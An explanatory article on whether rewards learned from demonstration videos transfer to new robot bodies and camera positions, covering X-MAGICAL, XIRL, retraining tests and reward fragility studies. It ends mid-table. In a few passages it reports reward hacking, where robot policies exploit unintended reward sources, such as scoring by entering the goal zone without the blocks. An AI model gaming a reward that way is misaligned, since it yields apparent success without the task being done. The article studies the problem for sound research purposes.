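# Testing whether a learned robot reward works on new robot bodies and camera positions

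## What is being tested when a learned reward meets a new robot or camera?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a robot by trial and error. The robot tries actions, receives a number, the reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, which is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The aim is a policy π that maximizes the expected sum

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

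where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. What the robot ends up doing therefore depends heavily on where r comes from. In a simulator, a programmer can compute it from the positions of the objects. A real table offers no such readout, and engineers usually fall back on people who label each attempt or on hand-written scoring rules. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, describe the labeling as labor-intensive and the rules as brittle.

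A learned reward is an alternative to both. It is a function, fitted to data, that scores how well a robot is doing a task, usually from camera images. The data are often demonstrations, which are recordings of the task being done. In this field they are mostly videos with no record of motor commands. The general problem is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual problem of finding good behavior from given rewards. As Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives behavior and looks for the reward that best explains it.

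If a learned reward has captured the task and not just the demonstrators' appearance, it should also work for a robot that never appeared in the videos or for a camera in a different position, but this has to be tested experimentally.

### A sweeping task

Suppose three blocks lie on a floor with a marked zone at the far end. A laboratory has videos of people sweeping the blocks into the zone by hand, and of two-fingered grippers carrying them there. Every video ends in success. The laboratory uses these videos to learn a reward that scores any image of the scene by how close the task looks to being finished. It then uses the reward to train a stick-shaped robot that appears in none of the videos and can push blocks but not hold them.

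The example is a composite. The task and the stick come from *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), whose simulated benchmark, X-MAGICAL, has three sticks and a gripper but no people. The paper's human videos show other tasks, such as pushing a puck.

Roboticists use "embodiment" to mean the body of a robot or a demonstrator, including its shape, gripper, joints and possible movements. Some use the word more broadly. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, also count sensing, so by their definition moving a robot's camera changes its embodiment. For testing a reward, it is more useful to treat body and camera separately, because a reward may still work after a change in one but not the other. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), a study of how to collect robot data, similarly separates the shape of the end-effector (the hand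 or tool at the end of the arm), the camera's perspective and the scene's visual appearance.

### Why transfer the reward and not the policy?

In X-MAGICAL, a stick accepts two commands, one for moving forward or backward and one for turning. The gripper accepts a third, which opens and closes its fingers. A policy trained on the gripper therefore outputs a command the stick can't use. Removing that command doesn't solve the problem, because the gripper's way of approaching a block makes sense only if a grasp follows. The human videos contain no commands to copy at all. In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Zakka and Zeng (2022) give the example of moving pens between containers. A hand grabs all the pens at once, while a two-fingered gripper takes them one at a time. The goal is the same for both, but a one-to-one matching of their actions can be difficult or even impossible to define.

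The argument that rewards are inherently more transferable than policies predates the video methods. Arora and Doshi trace it to Stuart Russell, who held that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy unusable, while the purpose of the task stays the same. In an early experimental case, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their learned rewards could train new policies after significant changes to the training environment.

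Policies can sometimes transfer between robots. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained on an arm with six joints had an average success rate of 62.2% on an arm with seven, against 63.9% on the original. The policy specified the gripper's position and orientation and left the joint movements to each arm. This works when both robots can make the same gripper motion, so it would not work for a stick without a gripper. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *CEI* that robot policies often overfit to particular viewpoints, arms and grippers, and the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) finds that cross-embodiment methods still perform poorly when the target robot differs significantly from those in the training data. The case for transferring a reward rather than a policy is therefore strongest when the new robot has to do the task in a different way.

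Learned rewards have their own weakness because many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi mention the degenerate case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behavior optimal. Less extreme cases matter more in practice. In the gripper videos, "blocks in the zone" and "gripper in the zone" rise almost together, so a reward built on either would fit. With the stick, the two measures can differ because it can drive into the zone and leave the blocks behind. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out more generally, in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, that two rewards that lead to identical behavior in the training environment may lead to different behavior in a new one, where new options may exist.

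Demonstrations from several different bodies should reduce this ambiguity, and some theory supports this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied experts who share one true reward but act under different dynamics, meaning different rules for how the world responds to an action. Their guarantee for a single expert covers only small changes in the dynamics. With two or more experts, it covers any dynamics, provided that the experts' own dynamics differ enough. A toy example with two states shows why this condition matters. In both training worlds, the expert's actions have little or no influence on the next state, so its behavior carries almost no information about which state it prefers. A learner can then recover the exact negative of the true reward, because both experts are close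 to optimal under that reward too. In a third world, where actions do affect the next state, a policy trained on that reward does very badly.

For the sweeping task, this suggests that demonstrations from both hands and grippers should identify the reward better than demonstrations from two nearly identical grippers. The theory is only a guide here, because it assumes that all experts share the same states and actions and that the learner observes both. A stick and a gripper have different actions, and the videos don't record actions.

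### Familiar or new body, familiar or new camera

Two things can change between the training videos and the test, which gives four combinations. For the sweeping reward, assuming that all the training videos came from an overhead camera, they are:

| | Familiar camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar body** | A gripper, filmed from overhead | A gripper, filmed from the side |
| **New body** | The stick, filmed from overhead | The stick, filmed from the side |

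Testing the reward with a familiar body and camera shows whether it works at all. It could fail even here, because the demonstrations contain only successes, and a gripper that is still learning will knock blocks into places where no demonstrator left them. Zakka and colleagues ran this test before turning to new bodies. Passing it is not evidence of transfer, but unless the reward passes, nobody can attribute a later failure to the stick's shape.

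Testing the stick under the overhead camera changes only the body. How much a success proves then depends on how much the stick differs from the demonstrators, and Ai and colleagues complain that calling a robot "unseen" conveys little about this difference. They ask researchers to state how the new robot differs from the training population and what data from it were available at test time. They also distinguish a new pairing of task and robot from a new robot. If the training data had included the stick opening drawers, only its pairing with sweeping would be new, and the result would belong in the top row of the grid.

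Their paper also distinguishes between new bodies that can reproduce the demonstrated motion with different joints and those that need another strategy to reach the same goal. A long stick might push all three blocks forward together, much as a human hand does. A short stick has to move them one at a time, so halfway through the task one block is in the zone and two are far from it, an arrangement that may be rare in the human videos. Testing a reward on the long stick therefore doesn't show whether it works on the short one.

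Moving the camera while keeping the gripper is in one respect the cleanest comparison, because two cameras can film the same run at the same moment, so any difference between their scores must come from the view. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnyviewMeter* why scores should be expected to differ even when the task state is identical. A gripper approaching its target may move visibly across one camera's image but almost straight along another camera's line of sight. A cube resting on another can look the same as a cube standing behind it. A reward may therefore fail under a new camera because it misreads an unfamiliar image, which more training might fix, or because the image lacks the necessary evidence. If a block is out of sight, for example, only another camera helps.

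The remaining combination, a new body under a new camera, is probably the closest to practice. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) points out that changing the robot inherently brings different camera configurations. A success supports the broadest claim in the grid, at least for that body and camera. A failure is difficult to interpret unless the experimenters have also changed the body and the camera separately. Even a reward that passes both separate tests may fail the joint one, because the changes can interact. For example, a long stick may block the view of a side camera that could see clearly past a small gripper.

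### Scoring a video and training a robot

In each of the four combinations, researchers can ask two questions. One is whether the reward scores recorded video correctly. To test this for the stick, they record it sweeping both well and badly, score the recordings with the learned reward, and compare those scores with a ground-truth reward, which is the simulator's or a human judge's measure of how much of the task was done. They often summarize the comparison with the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true scores. Lee and colleagues grade whole attempts from 1 to 5, so an error below 1 means the model's scores are off by less than one grade on average.

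The other question is whether the reward can train the stick to sweep. Here the researchers freeze the reward, let the stick learn a new policy from it, and count how often the blocks end up in the zone. Theorists define transfer in these terms. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the failure of a learned reward r under dynamics P as

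$$\text{SubOpt}(r, P) = V_P^{\star}(r^{E}) - V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r^{E}).$$

The first term is the best value any policy could achieve under the true reward r^E. The second is the value, also under r^E, of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. A difference of zero means perfect transfer, and the learned reward's own score is not used in the calculation.

Testing a reward on recordings and training a robot with it can give different results. Training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its reward, which takes it into situations that no recording contains. If driving the stick into the zone without any blocks earned a high score, a test on recordings might never reveal it, but a robot could well discover it while learning. Conversely, a reward with wrong numbers may still train a robot well if it favors the right behavior. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*,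 Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of both possibilities and add that policy success also depends on exploration, the policy's architecture and how the experimenters reset the scene. A robot with a good reward may therefore fail to learn because its learning algorithm is poor.

A model that scores a finished clip can use its later frames, but a model that rewards a robot at every step can use only the frames recorded so far. Tu and colleagues note that accuracy on full clips does not by itself show that a model will work well in live use.

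Evidence is mixed on how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the success of policies trained with it. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between policy success and accuracy on held-out attempts (those kept out of the reward's training data). *Robometer* (2026), which describes a general-purpose reward model, likewise reports that gains on reward metrics carried over to policy success. In *Grana* (2026), a comparison of four reward sources, lower scoring error went with higher or equal success on two held-out tasks, but the counts are small. On one task, the success rate was 65% (13 of 20 trials), against 50% (10 of 20) for the best competitor. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), by contrast, reward models that differed markedly in how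 well they predicted preferences produced policies of similar quality across 12 control tasks.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Lee and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality, including an off-the-shelf model and partly trained checkpoints. A correlation across such a wide range may be little help in choosing between two good models. Their reward models had also learned from recordings of the same simulated tasks, so the result belongs in the familiar-body, familiar-camera corner of the grid. It doesn't show that accurate scores on videos of a stick would predict how well the stick learns.

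### Overlap and shared appearance

Demonstration overlap can make a test easier than its label suggests. It means that the training and test demonstrations have similar tasks, starting states, behavior or sources, or use nearly identical robot bodies. When overlap is high, a reward may score a nominally new robot correctly because the robot is doing almost exactly what the training demonstrators did.

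Shared visual statistics are visual features that the training and test images have in common, such as the background, colors and framing. For instance, a reward that responds to how much of a pink zone the blocks cover could pass a test on any number of new robot bodies but fail if the floor's color changed.

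## How does a simulated benchmark hold out a robot body, and what did it find?

X-MAGICAL, the benchmark that includes the sweeping task, is based on an earlier benchmark, MAGICAL, which changed the scene but not the robot. Researchers had usually evaluated imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from demonstrations, in the same setting that produced the demonstrations. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) objected that such tests reward exact reproduction and reveal little about how the program would perform in other settings. Each of MAGICAL's eight tasks therefore has a demonstration variant (a fixed starting arrangement in which people record every demonstration) and several test variants without demonstrations.

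A test variant usually changes one aspect of the scene, so a drop in the score helps identify what the learner had wrongly relied on. The change may be to the positions, colors or shapes of the blocks, or to the friction or motor strength. A robot that learned from a demonstration with a red square may have to push a yellow circle instead. Standard imitation algorithms did badly, particularly after large changes in the blocks' positions or colors. Randomly distorting the training images or training on several tasks together sometimes helped with small changes, but not with extreme ones.

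MAGICAL varies the scene but keeps the same robot body. All its variants share one set of observations and one set of actions, so the same policy can run in each of them. X-MAGICAL fixes the scene and changes the robot, and a policy trained with a gripper can't run unchanged when a stick replaces it. According to Zakka and colleagues' project page, the benchmark is meant to test how well imitation and reward learning adapt to systematic differences between the demonstrator's body and the learner's.

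### Four bodies and one task

X-MAGICAL sets the sweeping task in two dimensions, with a pink zone at the top of the workspace. The robot always starts below the blocks, which lie at the same height with random gaps between them. A fixed camera points straight down and captures the whole workspace. Only the starting positions vary, so the background, colors and framing are the same for every body.

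The three sticks differ only in length. The gripper is round and has two arms. Like the short stick, it often has to move the blocks one at a time. Zakka and colleagues mapped where each robot traveled during its demonstrations and found that the gripper covered much more of the workspace than the long stick.

The demonstrators were themselves trained policies. For each body, the researchers trained a policy on the ground-truth reward, which is the fraction of the three blocks inside the zone. They used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous movements. They then ran each policy and discarded its failures until they had 1,000 successful demonstrations per body. The main differences between the bodies are as follows:

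| Body | Commands | Mean demonstration length (steps) | Episode limit (steps) | Training budget for a new policy (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 2 | 48.0 | 50 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | 2 | 59.9 | 100 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | 2 | 81.7 | 100 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | 3 | 110.8 | 100 | 500,000 |

The gripper's demonstrations are longer on average than the paper's stated episode limit, so some of them must have run under a longer limit. A new gripper policy therefore has less time to finish than the average demonstration took.

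These differences in length rule out the simplest reward from video, which compares the robot with a demonstrator at the same time step. At step 30, a long stick may be more than halfway through the task, while a gripper may still be working on its first block. A reward that works across robot bodies has to match them by their stage in the task rather than by time step.

### How XIRL turns videos into a reward

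XIRL, the method that X-MAGICAL was built to test, learns this matching without labels. Its central part is an encoder φ, a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, here a list of 32 numbers. The encoder is trained with temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), a procedure from earlier research on aligning videos. TCC adjusts the encoder so that matching a frame to its counterpart in another video, then matching that counterpart back to the first video, leads to the original frame.

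Let $V_i^t$ be the embedding of frame t in video i. The procedure first looks for the most similar point in a second video, j. Picking a single frame would make the calculation hard to optimize, so TCC takes a weighted average of all the frames in video j and gives the most similar ones the most weight:

$$\widetilde{V}_{ij}^{t} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k V_j^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\|V_i^t - V_j^k\|^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\|V_i^t - V_j^l\|^2}}.$$

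It then searches in the opposite direction. Each frame k of video i receives a weight according to how close it is to this average, and the weights give an expected frame number:

$$\beta_{ijt}^{k} = \frac{e^{-\|\widetilde{V}_{ij}^{t} - V_i^k\|^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\|\widetilde{V}_{ij}^{t} - V_i^l\|^2}}, \qquad \mu_{ij}^{t} = \sum_{k} \beta_{ijt}^{k}\, k.$$

If the round trip works, it ends at the frame where it began. The loss is the squared distance by which it misses:

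$$L_{ij}^{t} = (\mu_{ij}^{t} - t)^2.$$

Suppose the trip starts at frame 20 of a long-stick video, passes through a short-stick video and returns at frame 26. The loss is then 36, and training changes the encoder to reduce it. To do so, the encoder needs a feature that changes as the task advances in both videos. Stick length doesn't work because it is the same in every frame of a video, so it can't distinguish frame 20 from frame 26. The encoder therefore tends to place frames from the same stage of the task close together, whichever body they show. Training doesn't require labels for which robot is in a video or which frames correspond, but the videos must pass through corresponding stages.

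To turn the encoder into a reward, Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of the last frames of all N demonstrations, where $L_i$ is the length of video i. The result is a goal embedding,

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(v_i^{L_i}),$$

and the reward for a state s is the scaled negative squared distance to it:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|_2^2.$$

The constant κ is the average distance between the demonstrations' first frames and the goal. If that distance is squared, as it is in the formula, a typical starting image scores about −1 and a finished task about 0.

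The loss has no term for the blocks, so any feature that advances steadily through all the videos would satisfy it. One candidate is the robot's height in the image, since every robot starts below the blocks and the zone is at the top. Height would work fairly well for a long stick that goes up once, but badly for a short stick or a gripper that keeps going back down for the next block. Whichever body the experimenters leave out, the training set still includes at least one of those two, which should push the encoder toward tracking the blocks.

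### Leaving one body out

The main experiment has four versions, each holding out a different body. To test the gripper, for example, the researchers train the encoder on videos of the three sticks, compute the goal embedding and freeze both. They then train a new policy for the gripper from scratch with soft actor-critic, using the frozen reward to score each image. Every 5,000 steps, they evaluate the policy over 50 episodes. They repeat the training with five random seeds and plot the mean.

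Training budgets differ between bodies because some learn much faster than others. Comparing final scores across bodies is therefore unwise, but comparisons between rewards on the same body are unaffected. The shaded bands in the plots appear to cover half a standard deviation on each side of the mean, so the curves look more separated than they would with bands covering a full standard deviation on each side.

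Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL with several other ways of getting a reward from images. The simplest uses an encoder trained only to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and measures the distance to the goal as XIRL does. A goal classifier is trained to distinguish the last frame of a demonstration from earlier frames, and its reward is the probability that the current image is a last frame. LIFS learns features that different bodies share, but it pairs their frames by time, which assumes that the bodies all work at the same rate. The Time-Contrastive Network (TCN) learns an embedding in which neighboring frames of a video are close together and more distant frames are farther apart, without comparing one body's video with another's.

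XIRL learned faster than all of these when the training videos included the robot's own body. For held-out bodies, the paper reports that XIRL did significantly better than the goal classifier, LIFS and TCN. The comparison with LIFS and TCN is the most informative because both also learned from the demonstrations of the other three bodies, so XIRL's advantage can't come just from having seen sweeping videos. It seems to depend on matching different bodies by their stage in the task.

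Another comparison shows how much the choice of held-out body matters. The researchers tested encoders trained with SimCLR, a general method for learning image features, on the long and medium sticks. A SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, without further training on the sweeping videos, did much better on the long stick than one trained only on those videos. Both did poorly on the medium stick, and XIRL outperformed them. If features from ordinary photographs can guide a long stick reasonably well, success with that body is weak evidence that a learned reward captures what sweeping involves, and the medium stick is a harder test.

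### What the policy sees

In X-MAGICAL, the reward is computed from images, but the policy uses exact values from the simulator instead. At each step, these values are the robot's position and orientation, and each block's position, distance from the robot and distance from the zone. This makes 16 numbers per step, and the policy's input covers three consecutive steps, for a total of 48.

Giving the policy exact positions is a sensible way to isolate the reward. If the policy also had to learn from pixels, it might fail because it never learned to find the blocks, and the experimenters could not confidently attribute the failure to the reward.

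The policy's input already consists of the quantities that matter for sweeping, including each block's distance from the zone, so the reward only has to indicate which changes in those quantities are good. A robot with only a camera would also have to learn to infer those quantities from images, and it might need a more accurate reward to do so. X-MAGICAL therefore tests whether an image-based reward can train a new body when its policy receives exact information about the scene, but not whether the same reward could train a robot that sees only images.

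### Beating the ground-truth reward

The most surprising result in the paper is that XIRL taught held-out bodies as quickly as the ground-truth reward did, and sometimes more quickly. It sounds as if the learned reward were better than the truth. The explanation lies in how the simulator calculates its reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\{d_i \in G\},$$

where the indicator is 1 if block $d_i$ is in the zone G and 0 otherwise. This can take only four values. A robot that pushes a block almost to the zone gets the same zero as one that spins in a corner, and it has to deliver a block by chance before it learns anything. Roboticists call such a reward sparse. XIRL's reward is dense, meaning that it can change with every image.

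The comparison therefore shows that the learned reward gives useful guidance during the task, even for a body that was absent from the videos. This is a real achievement, but the benefit is faster learning, since the demonstrators learned the task from the same sparse reward with enough training. A harder comparison would be with a hand-written dense reward, such as the blocks' average distance from the zone. The simulator already computes those distances for the policy.

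A second group has reproduced the result for one body, the medium stick, which is longer than one training body and shorter than another. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, held out this body and used the original reinforcement learning code, five seeds and 200 successful demonstrations for each training body. XIRL again outperformed the ground-truth reward, and its policies consistently pushed in all three blocks.

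The plots also suggest why the robot learned quickly with XIRL's reward. During a successful run, the reward kept giving positive signals while the robot moved away from the zone to collect more blocks, whereas the ground-truth reward is flat then. A reward based mainly on the robot's height in the image would have fallen, so the plot is some evidence that XIRL's reward doesn't rely on that shortcut, though it shows only one successful run.

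Mattson and colleagues then replaced the successful demonstrations with ones that delivered anywhere from none to all of the blocks. XIRL failed with this mixture, and the held-out medium stick could not get even one block close to the zone. The goal embedding still came from known successes, so the problem was in the encoder. The researchers suspect that TCC matched the endings of failed videos with those of successful ones and so learned to score both highly. A reward trained on 5,000 comparisons between pairs of mixed-quality demonstrations did much better on the same stick. Its policies still tended to push as many blocks as they could in a single sweep, apparently because the reward rose little for going back after two were in.

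### Success rates by body

The original paper and the rerun both present their policy results as curves. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports XIRL's success rates in a table. That paper used X-MAGICAL to evaluate a different method, which needs no demonstration videos. Instead, a policy learns to follow a rough plan made by an imaginary point that can pick up blocks without physically gripping them.

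| Body | XIRL success rate | Plan-following method |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 100% | 100% |
| Medium stick | 88.1% | 96.9% |
| Short stick | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| Gripper | 72.3% | 63.3% |

Tao and colleagues don't say who ran XIRL or whether its reward had been trained without the body in question. If the training videos included the gripper, the 72.3% would be a result for a body the reward had already seen. The margins of error, such as 3.4 points for the short stick, are what one would expect from 128 episodes of a single policy. If that is how they were calculated, they leave out the variation between training runs, which is often larger in reinforcement learning.

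The table is still a useful guide to difficulty, because two very different methods produce the same ranking of the four bodies. Both reach 100% on the long stick and do worst on the gripper. The gripper is also the body least like the others, so an experimenter who could hold out only one body would learn most from holding out the gripper. A benchmark average over all four would give equal weight to the long stick, where neither method has room to improve.

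### From human videos to a simulated arm

In X-MAGICAL, the demonstrators and the learner are simple shapes in the same drawing. Zakka and colleagues also tested a much wider gap between demonstrator and learner, with videos of people pushing a puck on a real table and a simulated Sawyer, an industrial robot arm, as the learner. They trained one encoder only on the human videos, froze the reward and gave the arm 200,000 steps to learn. The arm learned more efficiently than it did with the environment's sparse reward alone.

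It also learned more efficiently than with Reinforcement Learning from Videos (RLV), an earlier method that requires people to label matching pairs of human and robot frames. However, the RLV curve came directly from the RLV paper, which used a different implementation of soft actor-critic, so some of the gap may be due to the learning algorithm. As in the sweeping task, the policy received exact coordinates, this time of the arm's tip and the puck.

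This experiment changed the images as well as the body, since the reward had learned from real video and had to score simulated pictures, which makes its success more impressive. But pushing a puck leaves little room for different strategies, so unlike the tests with the short stick and the gripper, this experiment doesn't test whether a reward accepts another way of doing the task.

The researchers made X-REAL, a dataset of 93 real videos of nine hands and tools moving five pens into one cup and then into another. They include a five-fingered hand, tweezers, kitchen tongs and a pair of ski gloves. Average demonstration times range from 10.8 seconds for the five-fingered hand, which can take all the pens at once, to 38.1 seconds for a clamp.

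Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder on these videos and plotted its reward on recordings they had set aside. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the final reward was about half that of a completed run, which is reasonable for a half-finished task. The training set included all nine hands and tools, though, so the plots only cover new recordings of hands and tools used in training. The researchers did not train a policy with this reward, and they had not yet trained one on a real robot with any XIRL reward.

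### Held-out bodies in 2025 and 2026

More recent simulated tests use more realistic robots or harder learning problems, but each gives up something that X-MAGICAL controlled. In Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, the policy has to learn from pixels. The paper's method, XIPER, first trains a video model to predict the next frame of an expert's performance. A second model, T, redraws images of the learning robot so that they look like the expert. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the video model gives to the redrawn frame:

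$$r_t = \ln p_\theta\big(T_\phi(o_t)\,\big|\,T_\phi(o_{t-k:t-1})\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the current image and k is 16 frames. The robot scores well when its recent movements, once redrawn, look like something the expert would do.

The body tests cover three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. In each, the learner has a thicker body than the expert, which changes its appearance and dynamics. Yang and colleagues froze the video models, trained policies for 10 million steps with an exploration bonus, and scored the policies by the ground-truth reward over three runs. XIPER beat the competing rewards in most cases across these tasks and eight others in which only the robot's color changed.

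However, the thicker bodies were not fully held out, because the researchers used 50 episodes of each one moving at random to train the redrawing model. Those episodes contain no expert behavior, but they expose the reward system to the new robot's appearance. The thick and thin bodies also differ less than a stick and a gripper do. A thick cheetah can run much as a thin one does, and XIPER's reward depends on this similarity because it measures how closely a robot's movements resemble the expert's. A video model trained on long sticks would probably assign a low likelihood to a short stick making three trips, even if the stick did the task correctly.

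*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports a far larger change of body. Its reward model comes from 20 tasks with ShadowHand, a simulated hand with many joints and fingers. The researchers used it to construct rewards for single-arm robots in a different simulator, without any data from the new tasks. The resulting policies succeeded in 64% of attempts at picking up a cube, 89% at opening a cabinet door and 80% at turning a faucet. A competing method, Eureka, needed up to six rounds of trials in the environment to reach similar rates.

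These figures are high for such different robots, but the test removes the difficulty that a camera-based reward faces. The model works with named quantities that describe the task, so it never has to recognize an unfamiliar robot in an image. The researchers also chose three new tasks whose relevant quantities the model already contained. The result supports the general argument that a description of the goal can still work when the robot's body changes, but it provides little evidence about whether a reward learned from pixels will.

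*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the strongest recent test of a camera-based reward. Its method, REDS, learns from videos divided into subtasks, each with a short written description. To score a new video, REDS infers the current subtask from recent frames, then estimates progress within it. The researchers trained REDS only on demonstrations by a Franka Panda arm taking an umbrella out of a stand, a task from the simulated suite RLBench. They then used the reward to train a Sawyer arm on the same task.

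The reward's training data did not include the Sawyer arm, so the body was properly held out. The Sawyer's policy learned with DreamerV3, which builds its own model of the environment from images, and did not have the exact coordinates that X-MAGICAL provides. On a recorded Sawyer demonstration, the reward rose as the umbrella left the stand, and Kim and colleagues report that the reward could also train a policy for the arm.

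The evidence for the trained policy is one learning curve on one task. The two arms are also fairly similar. A Sawyer can pull out an umbrella in much the same way as a Panda, so REDS has not yet been tested on a body that needs a different strategy, as the short stick does in X-MAGICAL. The researchers had predicted transfer only between robots with a similar number of independent movements, and they add that large changes in background or camera angle might still make the reward fail.

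## What does training a new policy on the frozen reward prove?

In X-MAGICAL, Zakka and colleagues judged a reward by what a robot could learn from it. This is the retraining test. For a stick that appears in none of the training videos, it has four steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that nothing the stick does can change it.
2. Give the stick a new policy with random initial settings.
3. Train that policy on the stick, with the learned reward as its only reward.
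4. Score the trained policy by the ground-truth reward, which played no part in its training.

The score means little without two comparisons. A second policy, trained on the ground-truth reward with the same body, algorithm and number of steps, shows how well the stick could have done. A policy that moves at random gives the score the stick gets without learning.

If the stick learns to sweep, then optimizing this reward, with this algorithm and this much training, is enough to get this body to do the task. That conclusion is narrow, but close to what an engineer with a new robot wants to know.

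### Why the original policy is no substitute

Many methods train a policy while they are still learning the reward. In preference-based reward learning, for example, a person watches two clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better one. The researchers refit the reward to these choices, train the policy on the updated reward, and repeat the cycle. If the resulting policy works, its success doesn't prove that the final reward is good, because the policy also trained on earlier versions of the reward.

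But that policy learned its early skills from earlier versions of the reward, and whenever it began to exploit a mistake in the reward, the next round of comparisons could correct it. A new policy trains only on the final version, with no further corrections. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found persistent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits unintended sources of reward, only when the human feedback was frozen.

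Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Older algorithms trained a policy to completion for each candidate reward, so every round included something like a retraining test. Newer ones save time by training the policy only a little between changes to the reward. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from these newer algorithms consistently failed to produce optimal policies from scratch, even in the environment that supplied the demonstrations. Retraining worked better when they averaged several reward models, used a more stable loss and occasionally reset the policy to random weights during reward learning. The resets probably help because the reward must again guide an untrained policy.

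A new policy can outperform the original. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) compared the two on simulated walking tasks. On a two-legged walker, new policies typically did slightly worse than the originals. On a four-legged robot, new policies trained with the paper's own reward method beat the originals at some amounts of feedback. One advantage of a new policy is that its reward doesn't change while it learns.

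XIRL learns its reward from videos before any policy exists, so there is no original policy whose results could be misleading. Its data can still have gaps, and these matter a great deal.

### A better policy with a worse reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about the retraining test, which earlier papers had usually covered only in a short section. The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose ground-truth reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large movements.

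A simulated judge compared pairs of 50-step clips, 2,000 pairs in all. It preferred clip σ₁ to clip σ₂ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}},$$

where R(σ) is the total ground-truth reward in a clip. The judge therefore usually chose the better clip but sometimes made mistakes, especially when the two were close. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, with total budgets of up to 8 million steps. For each budget, they learned ten rewards, froze them and trained five new policies on each, which gave 50 retrained policies per setting.

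Larger budgets raised ground-truth return for the original policy but lowered it for the retrained policies. Anyone who chose among these rewards based on the original policies would have picked the wrong ones.

McKinney and colleagues attribute this to data coverage. With a budget of 8 million steps, most of the clips that the judge compared showed good running, whereas the clips from the 1-million-step budget covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. A new policy begins by stumbling, and a reward fitted mostly to good running contains little information about how a cheetah gets from stumbling to running. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, supported by example datasets from the two budgets.

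They also studied a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow doorway. The ground-truth reward favors staying in the inside room. The original policy spent most of its time there, so few comparisons covered the outside room, and the learned reward sometimes gave poorly covered squares very high values by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

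In this experiment, the researchers calculated each new policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so bad luck in training can't explain the failures.

Replacing the reward network with an ensemble of five removed them. Each network learned from a different resampling of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalized outputs. The networks tended to make different mistakes about unfamiliar squares, so averaging reduced the accidental peaks. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so comparing only their scores would not have revealed its benefit.

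McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter training may not help at a larger scale. Both environments are simple, and HalfCheetah's ground-truth reward is almost a linear function of the network's inputs. In another small grid, training the original policy for longer did not noticeably harm the retrained policies.

The robot's body never changed in these experiments, so they strengthen the case for testing a familiar body first. A reward that fails to train a policy for a stick might also fail to train a new policy for the gripper it learned from.

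### Failure in a simple maze

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar failure in PointMaze, a task from Fu and colleagues. A point has to travel around a wall to reach a goal, and in the test version the wall is in a different place.

Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards and trained nine new policies on each. One reward came from regression, which fits a network directly to ground-truth reward values, and another from preference comparisons. Two more came from Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behavior from a policy's while training the policy to make its behavior indistinguishable from the expert's. The table gives mean ground-truth returns, where numbers closer to zero are better.

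| Reward used for training | Original policy, original maze | New policies, original maze | New policies, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
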